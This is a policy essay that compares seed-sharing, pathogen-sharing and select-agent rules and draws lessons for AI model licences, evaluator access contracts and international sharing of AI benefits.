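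This partly solves a problem Hess and Ostrom identified, that members of a commons prefer to leave enforcement to somebody else. However, FAO can act only on breaches it knows about. Providers have up to two years to report a transfer, and companies calculate their own payments. In 2025 Morocco proposed that the treaty's secretariat collect providers' reports on their contracts and share them confidentially with the governing body. Canada objected, and delegates dropped the idea.

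### How widely the seeds travelled

By August 2025, providers in 69 countries had reported 116,763 contracts with recipients in 189 countries. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) says that more than 7 million samples have been transferred. Around 2.6 million samples are available through the pool, more than twice as many as in 2013 and about 46% of all the samples that gene banks have reported holding.

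Recipients outside the treaty's member countries can also get samples. About 9% of the contracts went to recipients in non-member countries, which at the time included China, Russia and Mexico. These recipients accept the same duties as everyone else, although their governments have not promised to open their own collections.

CGIAR's centres have distributed about 6 million samples, most of which did not go to rich countries. Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Near East received 80%, and North America received 5%.

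The supply is much more concentrated. Roughly 87% of all samples came from CGIAR and other international institutions, a small group whose purpose is to give seeds away. Some members with large national collections have listed few or none of their samples as available. India has listed about 26,000 of its 278,000, the United Kingdom about 18,000 of its 848,000, and Morocco and Chile none. Some of the unlisted samples belong to crops that the treaty does not cover, so the gap alone does not show that a country is breaking its promises.

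The number of contracts is also a poor measure of commercial breeding. FAO's online system for concluding contracts had 28,661 registered users in 2025, up from 18,023 two years earlier, mainly because of a citizen-science experiment. Only about 9% of the users are organisations.

### What users owe and what they have paid

A recipient owes money when it sells a new variety that contains material from the pool and restricts others from using that variety for further research and breeding. The restriction can be a patent, a contract or a technical barrier. The rate is 1.1% of sales less 30%, or 0.77%, so a recipient with annual sales of $10 million owes $77,000 a year. If the recipient leaves the variety open to other breeders, payment is voluntary, though the contract encourages it.

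Alternatively, the company can pay 0.5% of its sales of every variety of that crop, including those that are open or contain no seed from the pool. This choice lasts for at least ten years. The table compares the two options for a wheat company.

| Annual sales of restricted varieties bred from the pool | Annual sales of other wheat seed | Owed at 0.77% of the restricted varieties | Owed at 0.5% of all wheat seed |
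|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | $77,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 million | $30 million | $77,000 | $200,000 |
| None | $40 million | $0 | $200,000 |

The 0.5% option is cheaper only if restricted varieties bred from the pool make up more than about 65% of the company's sales of that crop. Few companies are likely to reach that share, so most have a financial reason to choose the other option, which depends on tracing seed into particular products.

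Users paid $824,680 between the start of the system and May 2025, according to FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). That is 2.2% of the money the fund has received, and about $7 for each recorded contract. Even if every payment had been at the lower rate of 0.5%, the total would represent only about $165 million of seed sales over 18 years. Six users paid, and one of them, the Dutch vegetable-seed company Nunhems, contributed 89% of the total. Governments donated $33.1 million, about two-thirds of it from Norway and Italy. Seed-industry associations voluntarily gave $1.4 million, more than users paid under the contract.

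Most contracts could never have led to a payment, because many recipients are researchers or hobby growers with nothing to sell. Payment is also voluntary if competitors are free to breed from the new variety. Ordinary plant-variety rights usually allow this, so a company can have some legal protection without owing anything.

Breeding a new variety and bringing it to market also commonly takes around ten years, so nobody could have expected much money from the system's first decade. The delay becomes a weaker excuse for low income every year.

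Companies can also avoid the obligation by breeding from their own collections or buying seed elsewhere. They have a reason to do so, because the obligation applies however little of a variety comes from the pool. A company owes the same percentage on a variety with one distant ancestor from CIMMYT as on one bred almost entirely from CIMMYT seed.

Tracing is also weak, because the evidence that a variety contains pooled material is usually its pedigree, and the breeder keeps those records. The contract sets no fixed penalty for failing to pay. If a company owes $77,000 and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, paying is cheaper only if it expects a penalty of more than $770,000. An arbitrator who ordered it to pay only what it already owed would barely deter it.

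### Using a seed without receiving it

The contract applies to people who accept physical plant material. A breeding company can now look up the DNA sequence of a wheat line in a public database, find the version of a gene that protects it from a disease, and use gene editing to reproduce that version in a line it already owns. Because the company receives no sample, it doesn't have to accept the contract.

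Sequence data can only partly replace seeds. Traits such as drought tolerance often depend on many genes, and breeders have to grow the plants to see how they perform. But the data are most useful for the simple, valuable traits that companies are most likely to patent.

The seed contract may contribute to this problem. Recipients must share their non-confidential research results, which can include sequences, and anyone can then use those results without a contract. African and Near Eastern countries have asked recipients not to publish sequences from pooled seed without the consent of the country that provided it. Requiring consent would protect the providers' claim to payment, but it would slow the research that the pool exists to support.

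### The failed reform in Lima

The treaty's members began trying to increase payments in 2013. Their talks collapsed in 2019, largely over sequence data, and resumed in 2022. In November 2025 about 700 people met in Lima, Peru, for what many hoped would be the final round. The fullest account is Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025).

Developed countries wanted to extend the pool from 64 crops to all crop plants. They argued that a larger pool would attract more users and therefore more payments. Developing countries had supplied seeds for years and received almost no money from users. Many were reluctant to contribute more for the same promise of payment, and they insisted that each country should decide for itself what to share.

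Most delegations favoured a subscription, in which users would pay regularly for access to the whole pool, because it would bring in money sooner and more predictably. Some developed countries also wanted to keep the option of paying for individual products, which they said would attract more users. Different regions proposed payment rates that sometimes differed by a factor of ten.

Developing countries also wanted the contract to require payment for the use of sequence data. Some developed countries replied that such data fall outside the treaty, that the term has no agreed definition, and that payments should be voluntary. Several members worried that users would have to pay twice, since the Convention on Biological Diversity has set up its own fund for benefits from sequence data.

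On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed that members adopt a revised contract immediately and settle the payment rates and the list of crops at their next session. An advisory group would study sequence data in the meantime. The United States, Canada, Norway and several European countries supported him. The US delegation said that it had no mandate to continue the talks if members did not adopt the contract.

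India, speaking for developing countries in Asia, Latin America and the Near East, objected that the text had arrived late, in English only, after closed-door negotiations. Switzerland answered that a working group had negotiated openly for 12 years. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), in *Seed Treaty*, report that the previous draft had nearly 146 bracketed passages, which mark disagreement, and the chair's version had 42. They write for Third World Network, a campaign group that opposed the deal. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so the chair closed the discussion without an agreement.

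The complaints about procedure were reasonable, but more time would probably not have saved the deal. Developing countries were being asked to accept a contract that left the prices blank and required no payment for sequence data. They had little reason to trust that the money would follow, because the existing contract had raised so little.

The 2006 contract therefore remains in use. *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, an article in the trade magazine Seed World, warned that countries could drift back towards separate deals, with higher costs and more legal uncertainty for breeders. In 2026 the treaty's secretary, Kent Nnadozie, answered such pessimism by arguing that international cooperation should be judged by what keeps working after the meetings end. He pointed to the millions of samples exchanged and to Ukraine, which was about to become the treaty's 156th member. His figures are about access,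 but the dispute in Lima was mostly about payment. According to FAO's *How the world shares its seeds*, FAO presented a report on the system at that year's UN biodiversity conference. However, the Lima meeting had set up no formal negotiations before the next session in 2027.

### Usage policies and model licences

Standard terms could reduce delay and favouritism in access to AI models. Organisations had to lobby Anthropic for places in Glasswing, whereas CIMMYT has to supply seed samples to anyone who accepts the contract for a permitted use.

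A standard contract would probably best suit the outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. Their terms now depend on what each company offers. METR, for example, could publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol only with OpenAI's approval. A fixed contract could guarantee a minimum testing period, a level of access to the model and a right to publish, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. Companies could not reward friendly evaluators with better terms. The contract would bind evaluators fairly well because there are few of them, their identities are known, and they want to keep working with the companies.

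AI companies' usage policies are already standard in that ordinary customers cannot negotiate them, but each company writes its own terms and can change them. OpenAI can revise its contract for biology customers by posting a new version, whereas CIMMYT cannot alter the SMTA. OpenAI also decides whether to act on a breach, and may hesitate to punish a customer who pays well. An outside body with powers like FAO's could request records from both the company and the customer, and bring a case if the company did nothing.

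Licences for open-weight models are closer to the seed contract, because the recipient takes a copy away. BLOOM, a language model released by an international research collaboration in 2022, came with a licence that banned certain harmful uses and required anyone who passed the model on to include the same bans. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3 also required people to include the agreement when they redistributed the model, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Other developers use the MIT licence, a software licence that doesn't limit how people use the model.

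These licences have the same weakness as the seed contract, but it is more serious. A gene bank at least has an address for everyone it sends seed to. A developer who posts weights online may not know who downloaded them, and people can copy them to other sites without the licence, so the developer may have no idea whom to sue.

The threat of arbitration may not deter a user even when the developer knows who they are. It can influence a seed company that has assets and expects to be in business next year, but it means little to someone planning a deadly attack, and no award of damages could repair the harm. Contracts can settle who pays, who may publish and who must report misuse, but a developer cannot rely on them to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

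Distillation creates a gap similar to the one that sequence data created for seeds. A licence that covers only copies of the weights does not bind a competitor who trains only on the model's answers. Companies can ban this in their terms of use, but to enforce the ban they have to prove where the competitor's training data came from. If an AI agreement included payments, a small charge on all of a company's AI revenue would be easier to collect than a larger one on products derived from a particular model.

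The terms would also have to change quickly. Plant Treaty members spent 12 years trying to update a contract for crops that take a decade to breed, and any group of countries could block the changes. OpenAI released new cybersecurity models every couple of months in 2026. A standard contract for frontier models would need a body that could revise the technical conditions without unanimous consent, while keeping the basic rights of users and evaluators harder to change.

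## Trading virus samples for a share of the vaccines

Countries that supply the seed pool have received almost no money from its users but have kept sending samples. Indonesia had a similar complaint about influenza viruses, so towards the end of 2006 it stopped sending the World Health Organization (WHO) samples of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect.

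### Why Indonesia withheld its samples

Until then, countries had sent samples to WHO's influenza network for free. Its laboratories used them to track how the viruses were changing, and drug companies could obtain them without promising anything in return. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) links Indonesia's decision to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO had also acknowledged that some users had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that poor countries were giving away viruses and would not be able to afford the vaccines made from them.

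Supply was a problem as well as price. Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* describes governments scrambling to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs when the world could not make enough of either. A WHO official told Intellectual Property Watch in 2007 that influenza vaccination had been a "north-north process", since the buyers were mostly industrialised countries. In a pandemic, Indonesia might have been among the last countries to get vaccines even if it had the money.

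The same fear of a pandemic gave Indonesia leverage, because WHO could not easily monitor the virus without Indonesian samples. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which presents Indonesia's side of the dispute, describes the country as the hardest hit by avian influenza in both poultry and people.

Indonesia cited the Convention on Biological Diversity to claim the viruses as its sovereign property. Fidler thought the claim to sovereignty was plausible because the influenza network was not based on a treaty, so no country had promised to share its viruses. But he thought the convention was poorly suited to H5N1 because governments wrote it to protect plants and animals that people had conserved and cultivated, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

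The United States argued that withholding virus samples would violate WHO's revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. The regulations require countries to share "public health information" about serious outbreaks but don't expressly require them to share biological samples. Fidler describes two interpretations. In the first, the purpose of the regulations implies a duty to share samples for surveillance, though WHO's members can still negotiate separately over vaccines. In the second, "information" means knowledge and facts, so countries have no duty to send samples.

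Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in February 2007, and the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help Indonesia and five other countries build up vaccine manufacturing and a stockpile, but the dispute continued. In May, WHO's members asked its director-general to draft standard terms for sharing viruses and to find ways to share the benefits fairly. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

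Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories need recent samples to detect when a virus is adapting to people and to keep diagnostic tests accurate. It was also effective. Experts had already warned that developing countries would get little pandemic vaccine, but governments began negotiating seriously about it only after Indonesia withheld samples they needed.

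### The influenza framework's two contracts

The talks took four more years. On 24 May 2011, WHO's 194 member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. It does not cover seasonal influenza or any other disease.

WHO's *Influenza* (2024) explains how the system works. If doctors in Vietnam find a patient with a new influenza virus, a national laboratory sends a sample to the WHO network, whose laboratories share it with each other under a standard contract called SMTA1. They study the virus and may develop a candidate vaccine virus, a version that manufacturers can use to make vaccine. A company that receives this material signs a different contract with WHO, SMTA2, promising specific benefits in return.

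The laboratories can therefore study a new virus without first negotiating over vaccines. WHO bargains with the company, so Vietnam does not have to track down everyone who uses its sample.

A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments, according to the text of SMTA2 from WHO:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as the doses come off the production line
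- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license its technology without royalties to those manufacturers or to WHO

A footnote lets WHO negotiate vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. Companies that make other products, such as diagnostic kits, choose one commitment from a separate list, which includes donating kits and strengthening laboratories in developing countries.

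SMTA2 is less standardized than the seed contract. The 2011 text leaves liability, duration, termination and governing law to the parties, so WHO has to negotiate with each company. This takes longer, but the terms can suit both a large vaccine manufacturer and a small biotechnology firm.

The influenza framework also gives the steward more control over where material goes. A breeder can pass seed to anyone who accepts the seed contract, but a company holding influenza material may normally pass it only to someone who already has a contract with WHO, and it must report the transfer. WHO's members amended the framework in 2019 to clarify how SMTA2 applies to some indirect uses of the material.

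Manufacturers that use the network also pay an annual partnership contribution, currently $28 million in total. Most of it funds preparedness in countries with weak laboratories or disease surveillance. WHO reserves a smaller part for the next influenza pandemic and spends some on running the framework. A group of 18 independent experts, three from each WHO region, monitors the framework.

### What the framework has delivered

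WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed SMTA2 contracts, $350 million in contributions and support for 86 countries. WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Universities and research institutes can also sign these contracts, so the number of contracts is a poor measure of the number of doses secured.

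The $350 million is more than 400 times what users of the seed pool have paid under their contract. Influenza companies pay every year for using the network, so WHO does not need to prove that a product contains a particular sample. The companies also keep needing new material as the viruses change.

Companies have paid and countries have received help under the framework, but no pandemic has tested the promises of vaccines and medicines. The last influenza pandemic began in 2009, two years before the framework existed, and the framework did not apply to Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus rather than an influenza virus.

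In 2009 WHO collected donated vaccine case by case, often after manufacturers had filled the orders of governments that could pay. SMTA2 is meant to prevent this by setting aside a share of the vaccine during production. If the world's factories made 4 billion doses in a year, 11% would be 440 million, or roughly one dose for every 19 people on Earth. WHO might have to pay for some of them, because companies can reserve doses for sale instead of donating them.

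Even these doses might not arrive. The contracts bind companies, but a government could stop a factory on its territory from exporting vaccine until its own population had enough. WHO can take a company to arbitration, but a ruling might come too late to help during the first wave.

### The Nagoya Protocol's separate permits

The influenza framework pools the benefits of many countries' viruses. The Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, relies instead on separate deals. Each country may require foreign users of its genetic resources to get a permit and agree on what they will give in return. Some governments apply such laws to pathogens.

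Such permits can slow the response to an outbreak. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazil's laws on access and benefit-sharing delayed the release of samples and data to researchers elsewhere during the 2016 Zika epidemic. Brazil lost its leverage, and the negotiations became pointless, when the virus spread to Puerto Rico, where the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could easily obtain it. This single case does not show how often permits cause serious delays, but any country that bargains over a spreading virus could lose its leverage in the same way.

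The permits have also raised little money. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, of the law firm Covington & Burling, compiled the payments listed in 103 national reports that governments uploaded in the first half of 2026. Of these countries, 65 had benefit-sharing laws and 22 reported receiving money. Those 22 had received about $54 million in total over an average of eight and a half years, including $4 million for traditional knowledge. India received $35.1 million of the total.

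The convention's secretariat calculated similar totals from the reports, so the law firm probably added the figures correctly. The reports themselves are less reliable. Some countries reported zero, while others left the section blank, which may mean that nobody kept count. The total also leaves out non-monetary benefits such as training and joint research.

Together, the 22 countries received about $6.2 million a year from all the plants, animals and microbes their laws cover. The influenza framework collects more than four times as much from companies that use one group of viruses.

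Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that complying with these laws can cost a single large company from several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year, and that a few spend more than $10 million. Their estimates come from work with corporate clients, and Van Vooren has represented the pharmaceutical industry in the pandemic negotiations, so they have an interest in emphasising the burden. But even if the true costs are much lower, companies dealing with more than 100 sets of national rules are likely to spend a lot of money on lawyers that could have gone to the countries providing the resources.

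### What Article 12 promises

Covid-19 revived Indonesia's complaint on a much larger scale. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in wealthy countries had received two vaccine doses, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2% had received even one. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend the trade of samples for benefits beyond influenza.

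Article 12 establishes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and, "on an equal footing", receive a fair share of the benefits, including vaccines, treatments, tests and annual payments. The text leaves most of the system's rules to an annex ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

The article sets the shares for a pandemic emergency. Each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes, as it makes them. It must donate at least 10% of its production. It reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility depending on the manufacturer. WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need.

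For a company that makes 500 million doses of vaccine, the terms compare with the influenza contract as follows:

| Terms | Donated doses | Doses reserved at affordable prices |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza contract, both vaccine options at 10% | 50 million | 50 million |
| Influenza contract, both vaccine options at 5% | 25 million | 25 million |
| Influenza contract, 10% reserved plus technology licences | None | 50 million |
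| Pandemic Agreement, 20% target with the minimum donation | 50 million | 50 million |

If the company made 10 million doses a week for 50 weeks, WHO's target would be 2 million doses each week, at least half of them free. Delivering all 100 million doses in the final ten weeks would reach the same total but save fewer lives, because a dose does the most good early in a pandemic, when hardly anyone has immunity.

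The 20% applies only to participating manufacturers. If companies with half the world's output signed contracts, WHO's target would amount to 10% of world supply. The annex therefore has to give companies a strong reason to join.

Article 12 also calls for benefits in public health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic, but sets no percentages for them. It lists further options for the contracts, such as research cooperation and licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

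### Why the annex remains unfinished

Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have completed the annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their original deadline in May 2026, and WHO's members extended it by up to a year.

Much of the argument is about when a user must sign a contract. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union. Under the African proposal, countries or regional institutions would keep control of samples and raw data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The EU proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with a choice between open access and registration.

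Both proposals include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised databases and legally binding contracts. Both would also tag each sample and its sequences with a permanent identifier, so that others could trace their origin and how users passed them on. The tag would not oblige anyone to pay, and negotiators disagree about whether it could replace registering users.

More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The remaining dispute is whether the annex should include complete contracts or only minimum requirements, in which case WHO would negotiate the rest with each company. An EU proposal published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, defines a participating manufacturer as one that has "willingly entered into" a contract with WHO. The EU therefore accepts binding contracts for companies that join but resists imposing all the obligations on everyone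 from the start of research.

Governments also disagree about which pathogens the annex should cover and when a country must report one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many countries, particularly developed ones, want pathogens reported within 24 hours of being identified. The EU worries that a government might choose not to report a dangerous pathogen because it posed no immediate risk. Other governments want to assess the risk first, since scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population with no human cases nearby.

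During the September session, negotiators moved towards using both a list of known pathogens and a risk assessment for new ones. They did not agree whether sharing would be a legal duty. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that countries could not accept such a duty while developed countries opposed access contracts and benefits early in an outbreak.

The two-week November session also ended without an agreement, leaving the annex without a final text after nine rounds. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They had discussed how to distribute the benefits in a legally binding system and what laboratories and other partners should do. Negotiators planned further rounds for January, February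 and March, and aimed to finish before the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, in May 2027.

Some countries may not wait for the negotiations to finish. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that the United States had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health agreements by late April 2026. These agreements would oblige countries to share samples and data with the US government in return for health aid. A country that needs aid now may reasonably prefer this to a share of vaccines that do not exist yet. But if enough countries sign such agreements, those still bargaining together for better terms will have fewer samples and less data to withhold.

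### Binding payment or open sharing

South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the annex cannot oblige countries to share pathogens while leaving users free to choose whether to share benefits. South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Suppose a country uploads a sequence and a company uses it to design a vaccine the next day. If the country then asks for doses, it has nothing left to bargain with.

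Signing contracts in advance also avoids negotiations during an emergency. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states in September, said that benefits should not depend on "ad hoc negotiations" when certainty matters most (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's chief negotiator has criticised this emphasis on contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to.

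The main argument for open sharing is speed. A laboratory that needs to check whether its tests detect a new virus cannot wait while lawyers negotiate terms, and it may never sell anything. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that heavy obligations at the outset would slow research, burden small companies and drive users away from the system, and the Zika case gives this view some support.

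Scientists differ on whether to restrict the use of the pathogen sequences they publish. Health Policy Watch describes two outbreaks in which researchers shared sequences on Pathoplexus, a database where anyone could read them quickly. Swiss-based researchers published a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo limited how others could use their sequences of the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola.

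This points to a compromise in which scientists see the data immediately and companies take on their obligations when they start to develop a product. The *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026) from March took a similar approach, requiring commercial users to sign binding contracts with WHO and non-commercial users to accept terms and conditions. The distinction is imperfect because a university project can later become a company's vaccine, but it would spare most researchers from negotiating over products they will never make.

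Companies might still avoid the system by finding the sequence elsewhere. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan answered this objection in November by saying that "[a]vailability somewhere" differs from timely, lawful and traceable access. The difference gives cautious companies a good reason to join, but it may not matter to those in a hurry. Governments could address this by requiring manufacturers on their territory to sign contracts. South Centre complained in its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that the January draft contained no such requirement and no duty to enforce the contracts.

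### What countries could withhold from AI companies

Indonesia could bargain because it had virus samples that others needed and could not easily get elsewhere. Its position would have been stronger if it could also have made its own vaccine. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* attributes Brazil's relatively strong position on benefit-sharing to its economic and technological capability, including public investment in making medicines. Most countries without frontier AI models lack the capability to build them, so their leverage depends on what AI companies need from them.

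AI companies have already copied much of a country's public text and used it for training. Its government cannot recall that text, just as it cannot recall a published DNA sequence. It could still withhold new material, such as health records or recordings of a language with little presence online. Companies might want this material, but probably not enough to offer much in return. Withholding recordings could also leave models working poorly in the country's main language, which would mostly hurt the people who speak it.

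Electricity and sites for data centres offer more leverage because nobody can copy them. Before construction, a company can make several countries compete to host a data centre. Once it is built, the host's position is stronger because moving it would be expensive. A government could ask in advance for a fixed share of the centre's computing capacity for local hospitals and universities, much as WHO reserves a share of a vaccine factory's output. This would help countries with spare power and suitable land, but many countries have neither.

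A large country or a regional bloc could also require a company to share benefits in return for access to its market. A small country that tried this alone would risk losing the service without changing the company's behaviour. The poorest countries would have the least influence because they provide the least revenue. They can have more influence in negotiations over virus samples, because a poor country can be the only source of a dangerous new virus.

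Reports of software flaws and AI misuse resemble virus samples most closely, because they are new and urgent and help defenders everywhere. A national security agency might share them in return for access to a stronger model that it could use to repair its own systems. But as Glasswing showed, frontier models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, so another list of flaws would not be worth much. Staff who can check the findings and repair the software are scarcer, and a country could offer to train and pay them.

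A country that withheld reports of an attack would leave its own hospitals and banks exposed, along with everyone else's. Indonesia also put itself at risk by withholding influenza samples, but with AI the country would usually start from a weaker bargaining position. Several countries together might be able to offer a package of markets, sites and security cooperation, but they would have to resist the kind of bilateral deals that now complicate the pandemic negotiations.

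### Sharing AI's benefits

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI internationally, such as GovAI's, do not always require recipients to give something in return. The vaccine agreements still offer a partial model for each of the three options that Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish: sharing profits, access and resources.

Sharing profits would be easiest to administer if companies paid a regular contribution for a general purpose, as influenza manufacturers do. An AI fund could support power supplies, training or public services without anyone having to show which country's data had improved which model. But AI companies would have less reason to agree than influenza manufacturers, which need new viruses from the network, because they may already have everything they need from the countries that would receive the money.

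A company could share access by reserving part of the computing capacity that runs its models and offering some of that part free and the rest at cost. Reserving a percentage of capacity would be more useful than reserving a fixed number of requests if the company's output grew quickly. Users would still compete for the reserved capacity, so somebody would have to decide who got it.

This option differs from vaccine-sharing in two ways that matter for safety. First, a vaccine protects its recipient without enabling them to cause an epidemic, whereas a frontier model that helps to find software flaws can also help to exploit them. Reserved access would therefore need the same vetting and monitoring as paid access. Second, a company can close an account at any time, whereas nobody can take back a vaccination. The company's government can intervene too, as the United States did when it blocked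 Mythos 5 in June, so a contract with the company alone would not guarantee access.

Sharing resources means helping countries obtain computers, electricity and skilled staff. In the pandemic negotiations, the equivalent is technology transfer, which would let more countries make their own vaccines. Governments agree that production should be spread more widely, but not on how to do it. Technology transfer is often the benefit that recipients want most and companies are most reluctant to give, because it may create a competitor.

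The main objection to sharing only AI's products or profits is that neither replaces access to the AI itself. A health ministry that receives a medicine discovered with AI still cannot ask the model about a disease the company has overlooked, and a payment would not let a power company use the model to check its own software for flaws. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries in November, said that no country wants its response to a pandemic "to depend on charity". A government that relied on a foreign company for the results of AI could make the same complaint.

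For the most dangerous capabilities, however, finished products may be the safest thing to share. Anthropic's scanning service gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs without letting them direct Mythos 5. A benefit-sharing agreement could pay for similar scans of hospitals, water systems and power grids in countries that cannot afford them. Local operators would still need people and money to make the repairs.

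Influenza manufacturers promised a share of their vaccine before anyone knew when the next pandemic would come or whose product would work best. AI companies may likewise find it easier to promise a share of a future model's capacity before they know what it will be worth. Once a model gives its owner a large commercial or military advantage, the company and its government will have much more to lose by sharing it.

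## Checking who may hold dangerous biological material

The vaccine agreements set out what a company owes in return for a virus sample. Governments decide separately whether the recipient is fit to hold it, and until the 1990s the United States barely checked. Laboratories and individuals could transfer dangerous pathogens to each other without being licensed, registering or telling the government, according to the National Select Agent Registry, the federal office that now handles registrations.

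### Plague bacteria by mail

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a repository that supplies microbes to researchers. Harris had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), the collection told Harris that he had to run an established laboratory to open an account. He faxed false information on a forged letterhead, giving his home address as the laboratory's. The collection approved the account and shipped the vials.

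Harris phoned to complain that his order was late, and the experiments he described made the staff suspicious. They alerted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. No law stopped a private person from acquiring plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported a sentence of 18 months' probation.

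The collection asked a sensible question but accepted an answthat Harris could produce himself. A call to the local health department would probably have exposed him before the collection shipped the vials.

Congress passed a law in 1996 requiring the government to list the most dangerous pathogens and regulate their transfer, while keeping them available for legitimate research and teaching. The rules took effect in 1997 and covered laboratories that sent or received listed agents, but not those that only kept them.

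That gap became obvious in autumn 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held anthrax, and CDC could list only those that had transferred it since 1997. Congress then barred certain people from holding listed agents, and in 2002 it extended registration to possession and use.

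### From registration to penalties

The resulting Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by CDC and the US Department of Agriculture, works as follows:

1. The two agencies list the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. They must review the list at least every two years.
2. An institution that wants to hold a listed agent applies to register. It names the agents, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the institution must normally renew every three years.
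3. The institution's responsible official requests access for each person. As *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains, the official sends the FBI a form and two fingerprint cards. The FBI searches its records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious conviction. Approval lasts for three years.
4. The programme must approve each transfer before the sample moves, and the recipient must be a registered institution.
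5. Inspectors return, sometimes unannounced, to compare the laboratory and its records with the registration.
6. The institution must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release includes a worker's exposure inside the building.
7. An institution that breaks the rules may agree to a correction plan, have its registration suspended or revoked, or face a fine. The programme notifies the FBI of possible crimes.

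Penalties for registered institutions start light, as in the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied, but the criminal law is harsher. Under the 2001 act, anyone who holds a biological agent without a peaceful justification can go to prison for up to 10 years. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that prosecutors charged a graduate student with unjustified possession for keeping frozen specimens contaminated with anthrax. He had understood an instruction to clear out as permission to save anything useful, and his supervisors told investigators that researchers in his field routinely did the same.

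The anthrax letters also showed that a rule admitting only established laboratories does not guard against people who already work in them. Investigators traced the spores to a US Army laboratory and concluded that one of its scientists, who died before he could stand trial, had sent the letters.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* describes the response, which took until 2012. The government put the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm into a stricter category, Tier 1. Institutions that hold these agents must assess whether each worker is suitable before granting access, and must keep assessing them for as long as they work there. Workers report relevant changes in their own lives and in their colleagues'.

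### What the checks have found

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approved access in 2024, according to its annual report. Inspectors made 196 visits, and the programme approved 231 transfers. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records.

The FBI's records check disqualified 18 people that year, about one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country unlawfully and six had a serious conviction. The others were drug users, one person under indictment and one whom a court had judged mentally unfit. Four appealed, and all lost. None of these grounds is direct evidence that a person planned an attack. The check removes people whom the law regards as unreliable and may deter others from applying, but an attacker with a clean record would pass.

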